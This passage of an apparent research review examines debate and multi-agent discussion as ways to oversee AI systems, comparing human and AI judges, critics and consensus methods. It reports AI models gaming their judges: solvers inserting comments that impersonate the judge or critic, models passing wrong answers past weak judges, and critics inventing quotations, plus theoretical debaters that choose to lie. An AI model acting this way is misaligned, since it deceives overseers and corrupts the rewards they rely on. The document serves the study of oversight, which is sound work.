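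Random mistakes would be much less useful to Alice, because she couldn't predict where they would occur, and asking the judge again would correct many of them. A systematic mistake recurs each time the judge is asked, and Alice can lead the debate to it by splitting the claim. The average accuracy that all these experiments measure is therefore weak evidence of how a judge would do against a debater who has learned where the mistakes are. Reversing the default wouldn't reveal the problem either, since the judge has already made up its mind about 91.

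Voudouris and colleagues argue that juries could reduce the danger if their members don't share the same misconceptions. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that all the jurors share. If their mistakes are independent, a dishonest debater has far fewer claims to exploit, but some may remain. For example, if each of 11 jurors is independently wrong about 10% of the claims that a debate might reach, the majority is still wrong on about three in every 10,000, and a capable debater might find them.

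No experiment has tested this with people. Carro and colleagues did not choose their groups of three for diversity, and their debaters argued for assigned statements. They acknowledge that their results therefore concern average cases, whereas Voudouris and colleagues think the worst claims a debater could reach matter most. A test would have to let the debaters choose which claims to bring before the judge and give them enough practice to discover what that judge gets wrong. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) list developing protocols that limit the damage from systematic human error as one of the open problems.

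## Do weaker AI judges, and models trained on their verdicts, do as well?

Training an AI system on a judge's verdicts takes more verdicts than people can supply. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained very small models on school mathematics, and a run of 150 steps still needed 9,600 verdicts. At a minute each, those would take one person 160 hours. Larger systems work on tasks where a single attempt can take millions of tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word). Kenton and colleagues therefore expect developers to use today's AI systems as judges when training the next ones, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results.

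In the experiments with hidden stories, people were better judges than AI models. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that before they retrained GPT-4-Turbo as a judge, it agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to most models, because developers mainly train them to answer questions directly. A judge from the same model family as the debaters may also share their blind spots, and a debater in training can try thousands of arguments on it until one persuades it.

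### Debate compared with a judge working alone

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran experiments on nine sets of questions. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and either the same model or a weaker one judged. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, debaters and judges had the same information.

Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all the tasks, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant is wrong half the time. Comparing debate with the same judge answering alone is a harder test. When the judge couldn't see the article, debate led to more accurate verdicts than the judge reached alone, but less accurate ones than a judge that could read it. When no information was hidden, debate had a small advantage or none.

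Real advisers usually choose their own answer. When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, the judge was just as likely to believe it when it chose wrongly as when it chose correctly. Training on such verdicts would reinforce the consultant's mistakes along with its correct answers. When an opponent argued against the consultant, the judge accepted correct choices slightly less often and rejected wrong ones much more often.

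*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%. AI judges also read debates on the same subjects.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
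| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No (p = 0.068) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes (p = 0.044) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes (p < 0.01) |

Most of these judges could already answer the questions correctly, probably because the answers were in their training text. A judge that starts at 85% accuracy can gain at most 15 percentage points from a debate but can lose many more. Consultancy was no better for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

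Carro and colleagues instructed judges to hold either a true or a false general belief about the subject, so that they would start out wrong more often. This lowered their initial accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o from 54% to 61%, but made no significant difference to the other three commercial models. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a false belief, it was right 4% of the time before the debate and still only 20% afterwards. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model told to hold a false belief may simply be following its instructions.

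Larger panels were not significantly more accurate. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with planted beliefs voted after a debate, panels of three were right 53.8% of the time and panels of seven 56.3%. When votes were weighted by confidence, the figures were 55.3% and 62.1%. The copies probably shared many of their mistakes.

### A critic that is better than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, examines when debate helps a judge that can see everything. One model writes a computer program or solves a visual puzzle. A copy of that model, acting as critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. Both then comment for two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In June, the same team (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

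The table gives the judge's score (macro-F1, multiplied by 100), which is high only if the judge recognises both correct and incorrect solutions. If 61% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts all of them is right 61% of the time but scores only 38.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | With its author's defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
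| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

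Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairs as benefiting from debate because they compare it with consultancy, where the judge reads a solution and its author's defence of it. But in mathematics, that defence made every judge worse. Compared with a judge that saw only the solution, the gpt-oss pair gained nothing from debate in mathematics, and the weakest pair lost five points. That leaves three pairs with large gains and one with a modest gain. In those four, a single critique did about as well as a full debate.

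The first paper traces the difference to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. Both conditions held for the three pairs that benefited and neither held for the two that didn't, so the results can't show whether one condition would be enough. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had checked the solution itself 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one. When it didn't, it mostly summarised what it had read.

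Even the judges that benefited may have deferred to the critic's conclusion more than they weighed its arguments. The Qwen3.5-35B judge was correct in 87.5% of cases when the critic was right about a program, but in 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop occurs because critics tend to be wrong on hard problems, but Elasky and colleagues think that much of the judge's behaviour is "likely just rubber stamping".

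These critics also had little reason to mislead anyone, since they could agree with the solution and nobody trained them to win. A commenter on the June update objected that the setup is a way of improving a grader, not an adversarial debate. The objection is fair, and the results may not hold for critics that gain by deceiving the judge.

### Training on the verdicts

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, something scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In the following experiments, an AI judge gave the scores.

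Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate about stories that the judge, a retrained GPT-4-Turbo, couldn't read. They rewarded each speech according to how confident the judge was expected to be in that side at the end. On 433 test questions, the judge's accuracy rose by four points as the debaters improved, but there was no such trend when they trained a consultant in the same way. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had before training, and their success carried over to a different judge, GPT-4o, much better than the consultants' did.

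Training therefore didn't amplify the judge's errors in this experiment, but rebuttal contributed little to that result. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 68% after hearing a single consultant. It was right 75% of the time after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Most of the benefit came from giving the judge evidence for both answers from the hidden text.

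Wang studied training against a single judge, with no hidden text and no opponent. The judge saw a mathematics problem and a solution, and the reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no" when asked whether the answer was correct. The table shows four of the runs with the smallest model (half a billion parameters), before training and after 150 steps.

| Judge | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
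|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

All of these judges were larger than the model they judged, so a model doesn't have to be stronger than its judge to exploit it. Across 12 pairs of models and judges, how much the model ended up deceiving the judge correlated more closely with the judge's skill at spotting errors than with the gap in ability, though Wang notes that 12 pairs are too few to separate the two. The tricks that worked could be very simple. In another run, the judge with 7 billion parameters accepted a fluent solution that was correct until its last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

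The smallest model might not have improved under any judge, because it did not detectably improve when rewarded for correct answers either. But a model three times its size gained about five points in accuracy when rewarded for correct answers, and did not clearly improve when trained on the judges' verdicts.

### Does an opponent protect the judge?

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues compared training with and without a critic, using much stronger models. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the solutions. The judge's votes set the rewards, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

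Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the absent critic, and by 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained them. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, and the judge's ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones stayed about the same. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because without known answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

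This protection depended on restraining the critic. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, and Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions didn't help for long. It was rewarded only for attacks, and late in training it rarely conceded.

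When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to what it was with the normal judge. Replies can therefore help in training, even though they did not improve the verdicts that Elasky and colleagues measured without training.

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on a weaker judge's verdicts about mathematics problems. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to make harsh, baseless objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Here, training did amplify the judge's errors. Kenton and colleagues note that the problems were easy for the model from the start, and think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning.

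A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because this kind of training usually compares several solutions to the same problem and depends on correct ones getting higher rewards than incorrect ones. A judge that accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones rejects most good work, but it still rewards the solver more often for being right. If the critic wins every debate, all solutions get the same reward and the solver has nothing to learn from.

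The same reasoning applies to defaults. Suppose the arguments settle 40% of debates, always correctly, and a default decides the rest. If open cases count as rejected, correct solutions score 0.4 on average and incorrect ones score 0. If open cases count as accepted, they score 1 and 0.6. The difference is 0.4 in both cases, so the default doesn't change which solutions training favours. The default starts to matter once a critic that wins open cases learns to keep debates open, because the arguments then settle fewer and fewer of them. Allowing draws may not solve this, since Kenton and colleagues found in early runs that debates with draws did no better than training without a critic.

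The evidence conflicts on whether the critic has to be trained too. Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic was no better than none. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by having AI models write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions this way lowered accuracy, and adding an unselected critique reversed this. Selecting the critiques as well made no measurable difference. But this experiment covered only 28 problems, and selection is limited to what a model already writes. Training can lead a solver to use tricks it would hardly ever have tried before, and a fixed critic may be unable to rebut them.

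### Why the results differ

Hidden information explains much of the disagreement. Debate helped in the experiments where debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. Having an opponent also mattered in those experiments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants, who argue without an opponent, became more persuasive.

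The capability gap between debater and judge also matters, and Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in capability to the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, to learn much from it, and Gemma-3-4B may be too weak to assess its arguments. This doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 improved from almost the same starting accuracy as Claude Sonnet 4, or why people improved even though they were presumably the furthest behind the debater. Elasky and colleagues propose more specific conditions, based on how well the critic and the judge do on the task itself. Developers who have some questions with known answers could test these conditions before relying on debate.

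The effect of the task is the hardest to isolate, because researchers choose tasks whose answers they can check. In mathematics, a judge can try to redo the calculation, and the judge in the 2026 experiment could solve about two thirds of the problems without help. A judge can't check the soundness of a research plan this way, and Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a good one on such tasks. They suggest measuring accuracy on these tasks against a more powerful AI judge instead of correct answers.

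## When AI systems come to agree with each other, are they right?

In the experiments so far, debaters defended opposing answers and a judge decided between them. Researchers also use "debate" for a different procedure, which is more clearly called discussion. Several AI systems, usually called agents, answer a question separately, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) describes such agents as symmetric and cooperative, with no assigned sides and no judge.

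A discussion that ends in unanimity doesn't need a default outcome. But it has no opponent who gains by exposing errors, so agents that share a mistake have little reason to look for it.

### Unanimous after one round

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven AI models from seven providers to judge whether each of 600 computer programs was correct. Shu ran the programs on a full set of tests to find the right answers. The models first judged each program alone. Each then read the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and decided again. They did this three times. The table covers the 291 programs for which all seven models gave readable verdicts in every round.

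| | Before discussion | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous verdicts | 39.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Programs with a 4–3 split | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority verdict right | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% |

If this panel had needed unanimity, a default outcome would have decided about 60% of the cases before the discussion and 5% after one round. But the majority's wrong verdicts fell only from 24 programs at the start to 22 by the end, and the number of those verdicts that were unanimous rose from eight to 22.

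To find out whether the models had persuaded each other, Shu repeated the first round with less information. These figures are for 280 programs.

| What the models received before deciding again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first verdicts) | 43% |
| A request to look again | 84% |
| Random verdicts presented as those of other judges | 78% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 90% |
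| The real verdicts with reasons | 94% |

Most of the agreement appeared even when the models had no contact, so conformity can't be the main explanation. But contact did affect which way they changed their verdicts. When the models saw random verdicts, 89.5% of the changes went towards the majority shown. Reasons added only four percentage points. One model that had found a real bug gave up its objection because "the majority of reviewers" had called the program correct.

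Shu warns that discussion removes disagreement that could have shown people which verdicts to check. In the group of 291 programs, disagreement was a weak signal even before discussion, as the majority was wrong in 9% of split verdicts and 7% of unanimous ones. Close votes were more informative. Among all 600 programs, the majority was wrong in 35% of the 4–3 splits and 15% of the other cases. But 88 of the 98 programs with a 4–3 split were dropped from the later analysis because at least one model's output was unreadable, so the study provides little evidence about how discussion affects the hardest cases. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) reports that consultation similarly made agreement a poorer guide to which medical questions need a human.

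An AI agent may switch to its peers' answer without being persuaded by it. *Silent Dissent* (Ni, 2026) tested agents against scripted peers that unanimously gave a wrong answer to questions that require an intermediate fact. Some agents switched to the wrong answer, but their internal activity still represented the fact behind their original one. This was true in all four models tested, at least when they couldn't see their original answer. Ni notes that a model can work out the fact again from the question, so this activity may not be a memory of the original answer. Showing one model its original answer reduced how often it switched from 89% of the questions to 8%.

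*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies what went wrong in recorded discussions. Of 2,677 records with a flawed group decision, 1,913 included premature consensus. In 1,053 records, agents treated agreement as evidence.

### The same answer for different reasons

Three doctors who recommend the same drug are more convincing than one if their reasons are sound. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which three AI agents correctly recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One explains that it stimulates a receptor, another that it blocks a different receptor, and the third that it inhibits an enzyme. These explanations are incompatible, so at least two of the agents reached the right answer for the wrong reason.

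Wang and Yang had three copies of one model discuss roughly 1,000 medical questions for one round. When copies agreed on an answer, the researchers split the copies' explanations into steps and used software to measure how often the steps contradicted each other and how similar they were in meaning. On the harder set of questions, contradictions fell from 14.4% to 5.4% of the matched steps, but similarity also fell, from 0.80 to 0.77. Accuracy didn't change.

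The fall in contradictions may not be real. After the discussion, the three agents gave three different answers to about one question in seven, and Wang and Yang left these questions out of the contradiction rate. Counting them as contradictions would make the rate higher than among agents that never talked. On the easier set, the share of questions without a majority rose from 0.4% to 15.2%. Discussion can therefore make a default necessary more often, though it had the opposite effect on Shu's panel.

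Wang and Yang also required agents to support each claim with a named medical fact and to say whether they agreed with each other's specific claims. This made the agents' reasoning much more similar, raising the score to 0.91, but accuracy fell slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. Evidently, agents can agree on both an answer and the reasons for it and still be wrong.

### Why discussion may change nothing on average

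*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation for these results. Suppose five identical agents each start with ten units of belief, six on the right answer and four on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of giving the right answer. Each agent then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds one unit of belief to an answer for every agent that gave it.

If three of the five answers are right, the new belief in the right answer is (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), which is still 60%. If all five are right, it rises to 73%, and if all are wrong, it falls to 40%. These changes cancel out on average. In general, if an agent has *W* units in total and a share *p* of them on the right answer, and *c* of the *n* answers it reads are right, its new belief is

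(*pW* + *c*)/(*W* + *n*).

The average value of *c* is *pn*, so the average new belief is (*pW* + *pn*)/(*W* + *n*) = *p*. This makes the belief a martingale, which means it can go up or down but its expected value stays the same, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

Voting helps in this model even without discussion. A majority of the five agents is right 68.3% of the time before they talk. This falls to 67.5% after one round of discussion, because the agents have all moved in the same direction and their errors are no longer independent.

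The result depends on agents that start with the same beliefs, read everyone's answers and count them without weighing the reasons. No agent has evidence that the others lack, whereas the people in the conversations behind Aumann's theorem do. If the agents' starting beliefs differ, their average belief still stays level as long as they all read each other and hold the same total number of units. Choi and colleagues show that the condition can fail when agents in a line or ring read only their neighbours. Because the agents only count answers, the model leaves out the main reason for discussion, which is that a good argument might count for more than a bad one. Whether it does has to be tested in experiments.

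Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy when every agent reads all the others' answers.

| Model | One agent | Vote without discussion | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 77% | 74% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 72% | 69% | 68% |

For Qwen, voting beat two rounds of discussion only on arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time without discussion and 76% after it. The two methods were about equal on the other six sets. Discussion seems to have lowered accuracy on arithmetic even compared with a single agent, which was right 81% of the time.

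### When discussion does help

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes both the martingale result and a proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can beat a majority vote. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions. In the example above, if each right answer added two units of belief and each wrong answer added one, the average belief would rise from 60% to about 66% after one round.

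Confidence can provide this extra weight. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the right answer rises on average if agents count confident answers more and tend to be more confident when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) finds a similar rise if training makes an agent's own criticism of the discussion favour the truth. Choi and colleagues froze the answer of any agent that got the question right, which raised Qwen's accuracy to between 82% and 84%, but this requires knowing the answer in advance. When they used the majority's answer instead, accuracy was at most 76%, still slightly below the simple vote.

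*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of discussion into gains and losses. Suppose that, before discussion, most agents are right on 70 of 100 questions, only a minority is right on 15, and nobody is right on the other 15. If discussion brings the majority to the right answer on six of the minority's questions and one that nobody had right, but to a wrong answer on four it had right, the majority's score rises from 70 to 73. Discussion can therefore help only if somebody has or finds the right answer and the others recognise it. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) makes a related point in its title.

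Zhao and colleagues found that discussion brought no gain for an older model, Qwen2.5-3B. With the newer Qwen3-4B, ordinary discussion averaged 74.8% accuracy on eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 separate answers. Most of that difference comes from one set of 60 moral questions, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. On the other seven sets, the average gain was under one point.

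Jiang and colleagues compared discussion with standard debate on 620 difficult questions where exactly one of two AI advisers started out right. In the discussions, the advisers looked for the point their disagreement depended on. Weaker models acted as judges in both procedures.

| Advisers | Judge alone | Two separate consultants | Standard debate | Discussion | Always trusting the stronger adviser |
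|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Discussion did better than debate in 10 of 12 combinations of advisers, judges and question sets. But debate is easy to beat here, since a random choice between the two answers would be right half the time. Only the second pair did better by discussing than its stronger member did alone.

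Jiang and colleagues name four things an adviser can do at each turn. It can keep a right answer ("persistence"), change from a wrong answer to the right one ("recovery"), give up a right answer ("overthinking"), or keep a wrong one ("stubbornness"). The shares they report for each model show how often it switched answers.

| Adviser | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
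| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o nearly always adopted the other adviser's answer, whether or not it was better. Kimi was much more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, which probably explains why discussion helped its pair.

The advisers agreed on nearly every question, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on, so it added almost nothing. More than a third of the discussions must therefore have ended with the advisers agreeing on a wrong answer and the judge accepting it. With stronger judges, standard debate did slightly better than discussion. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers are basically honest, whereas debate is meant to work without that assumption.

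Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found clearer gains when they mixed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In their first study, small models estimated how many plastic disks were in a jar, based on 14 photographs. The models then discussed each photograph in groups of three, exchanging short messages until they agreed. The average of three separate estimates was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and the group's agreed estimate by a factor of about 2.5. Models that saw the others' estimates without discussing them improved less.

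In the second study, the models rated 100 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Reviewers had selected half of them for oral presentations and rejected the other half. The agreed ratings matched the reviewers' decisions slightly better than the average of the separate ratings did, though these decisions are themselves an uncertain measure of quality.

Groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing in either study, as expected from the martingale argument. The best single model was more accurate than the mixed groups in both studies. But that model was Google's for the disks and Anthropic's for the papers, so someone who didn't know in advance which model to trust could still do well to let the models talk to each other. Diversity isn't enough by itself, since Shu's seven models came from seven providers and barely improved, though they had less room to improve because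 their majority was already right 92% of the time.

### Returning more than one answer

If agreement is a poor guide, a procedure can measure the remaining doubt and sometimes decline to answer. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses questions with known answers to set how much doubt to accept. Three different models discuss a multiple-choice question and each give every option a probability. A program then averages the three probabilities for each option.

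Suppose there are 99 questions with known answers. The program records the probability the agents assigned to the correct option on each question, and uses the fifth lowest of these 99 numbers as its threshold. For a new question, it returns every option whose probability is at least the threshold. If the new question is of the same kind, the probability of its correct option is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so the program leaves out the correct option at most 5% of the time.

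If the threshold is 10% and the agents give A 80% and B 15%, the program returns both and passes the question to a person. If they give A 93% and B 4%, it returns only A and acts on it. If no option reaches the threshold, the question also goes to a person.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 4,158 questions in eight subjects. The agents disagreed at first on 1,963 of them, and in 469 of those (24%) they ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. They also agreed on a wrong answer to another 117 questions, for a total of 586. The table shows how often more than one option remained after the last round even though the agents were unanimous.

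| Subject | Wrong consensus caught | Right consensus also sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| Engineering | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| All eight subjects | 81.9% | 31.9% |

Overall, a person would have to review about 1,095 right answers to catch 480 wrong ones. The method behaved very differently across subjects. In law, the agents' probabilities were so unreliable that the program kept options with a probability as low as 0.3%, and it returned almost seven of the ten options on average. It settled only 6.2% of the law questions by itself. In mathematics, it settled nearly every question and caught four of the 35 cases of wrong consensus.

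A much simpler rule, which acts only if the top option has at least 95%, caught 79.4% of cases of wrong consensus and sent 26.8% of cases of correct consensus to a person. Wang and colleagues accept that this rule performs about as well as conformal prediction. Conformal prediction also provides a list of the options still open and a guarantee on how often that list contains the right one. The guarantee applies to a round chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a program that stops as soon as one option remains. It also holds only on average, across questions similar to those with known answers. Overseers can't count on that similarity if the questions are harder than any that people can check, or if an AI system can choose where to make its mistakes.

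### Two agents or three

The agents in these experiments had no stake in the answer. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) considers highly capable agents that know the right answer but mainly want a human to pick theirs. They commit to answers one after another, and each sees the earlier ones. If they all give the same answer, the human must accept it without a debate. Otherwise, the agents present evidence over several rounds, and the human chooses the answer that then seems most likely. One agent, picked at random from those that gave the chosen answer, gets the credit.

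Suppose there are two possible answers, the true one is slightly easier to argue for, and the agents slightly prefer the human to be wrong. With two agents, the true answer wins any debate, so the second agent always gives it. The second agent then shares the credit if the first agent told the truth and takes all of it if the first agent lied. The first agent can foresee this, so it also tells the truth.

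With three agents, the majority's answer wins, because the true answer's advantage is too small to outweigh one extra supporter. If the first two disagree, the third can win with either answer, so it chooses the false one. The second agent can foresee this and lies even if the first told the truth, because it will then share the credit with one other agent instead of two. The first agent would be outvoted if it told the truth, so it lies too.

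Sornwanee proves that this pattern continues for larger numbers of agents. Under these assumptions, every agent tells the truth if the number of agents is even and lies if it is odd. The pattern reverses if the false answer is slightly easier to argue for and the agents slightly prefer the human to be right. Whether the number is even or odd matters because the strength of the evidence breaks ties, which only an even number of agents can produce. When the number is odd, the agents' slight preference about whether the human is right determines the outcome.

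These results hold only if there are enough rounds of evidence to overcome the human's starting belief. Suppose the human is 90% confident in the false answer, and each round of a debate between two agents moves the log-odds 0.1 towards the truth. The true answer then needs 22 rounds to overtake the false one. If debates are limited to ten rounds, the false answer would win, so both agents give it from the beginning. If the human had started 90% confident in the true answer, both agents would have given that one. The human's starting belief thus acts as a default, but it is hard to notice because the agents agree either way and never hold the debate that might have revealed it.

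The model is fragile because its outcome depends on the direction of two very small preferences or advantages. It also assumes that the human judges evidence without considering why an agent chose it. The rule that unanimous answers skip the debate is easier to change, since a designer could assign one agent to argue against any unanimous answer. This would provide the opponent that discussion lacks.

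## What if people disagree about values or about what counts as evidence?

An agent that objects to a unanimous answer helps only if the judge accepts its objections as evidence. Two careful judges can read the same debate and disagree more afterward because they trust different sources. People can also agree on all the facts and still want different things.

### Endless evidence and lasting disagreement

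Economists often justify assuming a common prior by saying that experience will produce one. With enough evidence, people who start with different beliefs should all learn the truth, as long as none of them ruled it out at the start. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that this can fail if people are even slightly unsure how the evidence relates to the truth.

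Suppose Alice thinks a machine has a 33% chance of being safe, and Bob thinks it has a 67% chance. An unlimited number of inspectors then report whether it is safe. Alice thinks inspectors are right 75% of the time, and Bob thinks 77%. Each is 99% sure that the true accuracy is within half a percentage point of their own figure, and allows a 1% chance that it is anywhere from 0 to 100%.

| Share of inspectors who say "safe" in the long run | Alice's final belief that it is safe | Bob's final belief that it is safe |
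|---|---|---|
| 77% | 33% | Almost 100% |
| 75% | Almost 100% | 67% |
| 60% | 33% | 67% |
| 25% | Almost 0% | 67% |

If 75% of inspectors say "safe", Alice sees what she expected from a safe machine. Bob did not expect 75%. The machine could be safe and the inspectors right 75% of the time, or unsafe and the inspectors right 25% of the time. He considered those two accuracy rates equally unlikely, so he returns to his starting belief. Before the first report, each of them is about 99% sure of learning the truth while the other fails to. Shrinking the 1% doubt doesn't help, and neither does moving the two figures closer together, as long as each person's margin shrinks too.

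If Alice and Bob had no doubts about the inspectors, they would agree in every row. But they would have to keep believing in 75% and 77% even after a million reports had pointed to 60%. Acemoglu and colleagues think people should question their assumptions in such cases. For example, someone who takes nuclear residue at three sites as a sign of a country's secret weapons programme would have reason to suspect a faulty detector if it found residue in every building.

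The theorem establishes only that some small doubts have this effect. People still come to agree if their doubts follow a normal distribution, which makes large surprises extremely unlikely. Bob would then still read 75% as strong evidence of safety, because 75% is much closer to what he expects from a safe machine than from an unsafe one. Agreement can fail if large surprises are more likely, as they are when people are also unsure how much doubt to have.

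Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that beliefs can stay close for a long time before they separate. After 100 reports, 75 of them "safe", Alice and Bob can't yet tell 75% from 77%, and both are more than 99% sure that the machine is safe. After 20,000 reports in the same proportion, Bob can tell the difference, and his confidence has fallen back to about 67%. Debates are short, so this kind of disagreement should rarely affect them, but larger doubts about a source can divide judges immediately.

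### One report that moves two people apart

Suppose Alice and Bob both give a product a 50% chance of being safe, and its manufacturer then announces that it is safe. They agree that an honest firm would announce this 80% of the time if the product were safe and 10% if it were unsafe. They also agree that a dishonest firm mainly makes such announcements to cover up trouble, so it would make one 20% of the time if the product were safe and 80% if it were unsafe. They disagree only about whether this firm is honest.

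| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the firm is honest | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of the announcement if the product is safe | 74% | 32% |
| Chance of the announcement if it is unsafe | 17% | 66% |
| Belief that it is safe, before the announcement | 50% | 50% |
| Belief that it is safe, after the announcement | 81% | 33% |

Jaynes (2003) explains in *Probability Theory* that people learn from a report that somebody has made a claim, not that the claim is true. Distrust alone isn't enough to lower Bob's belief that the product is safe. If he thought a dishonest firm would make the announcement 80% of the time whether or not the product was safe, his belief would rise slightly, to 55%. His belief actually falls because he thinks the announcement is more likely if the product is unsafe.

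People do seem to reason this way. In experiments reported in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, participants believed a claim more after hearing it from a reliable source and less after hearing it from an unreliable one. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) describes a simulation in which scientists share all their data honestly but discount results from colleagues whose beliefs are far from their own. The same data can then make sceptics more sceptical and believers more confident.

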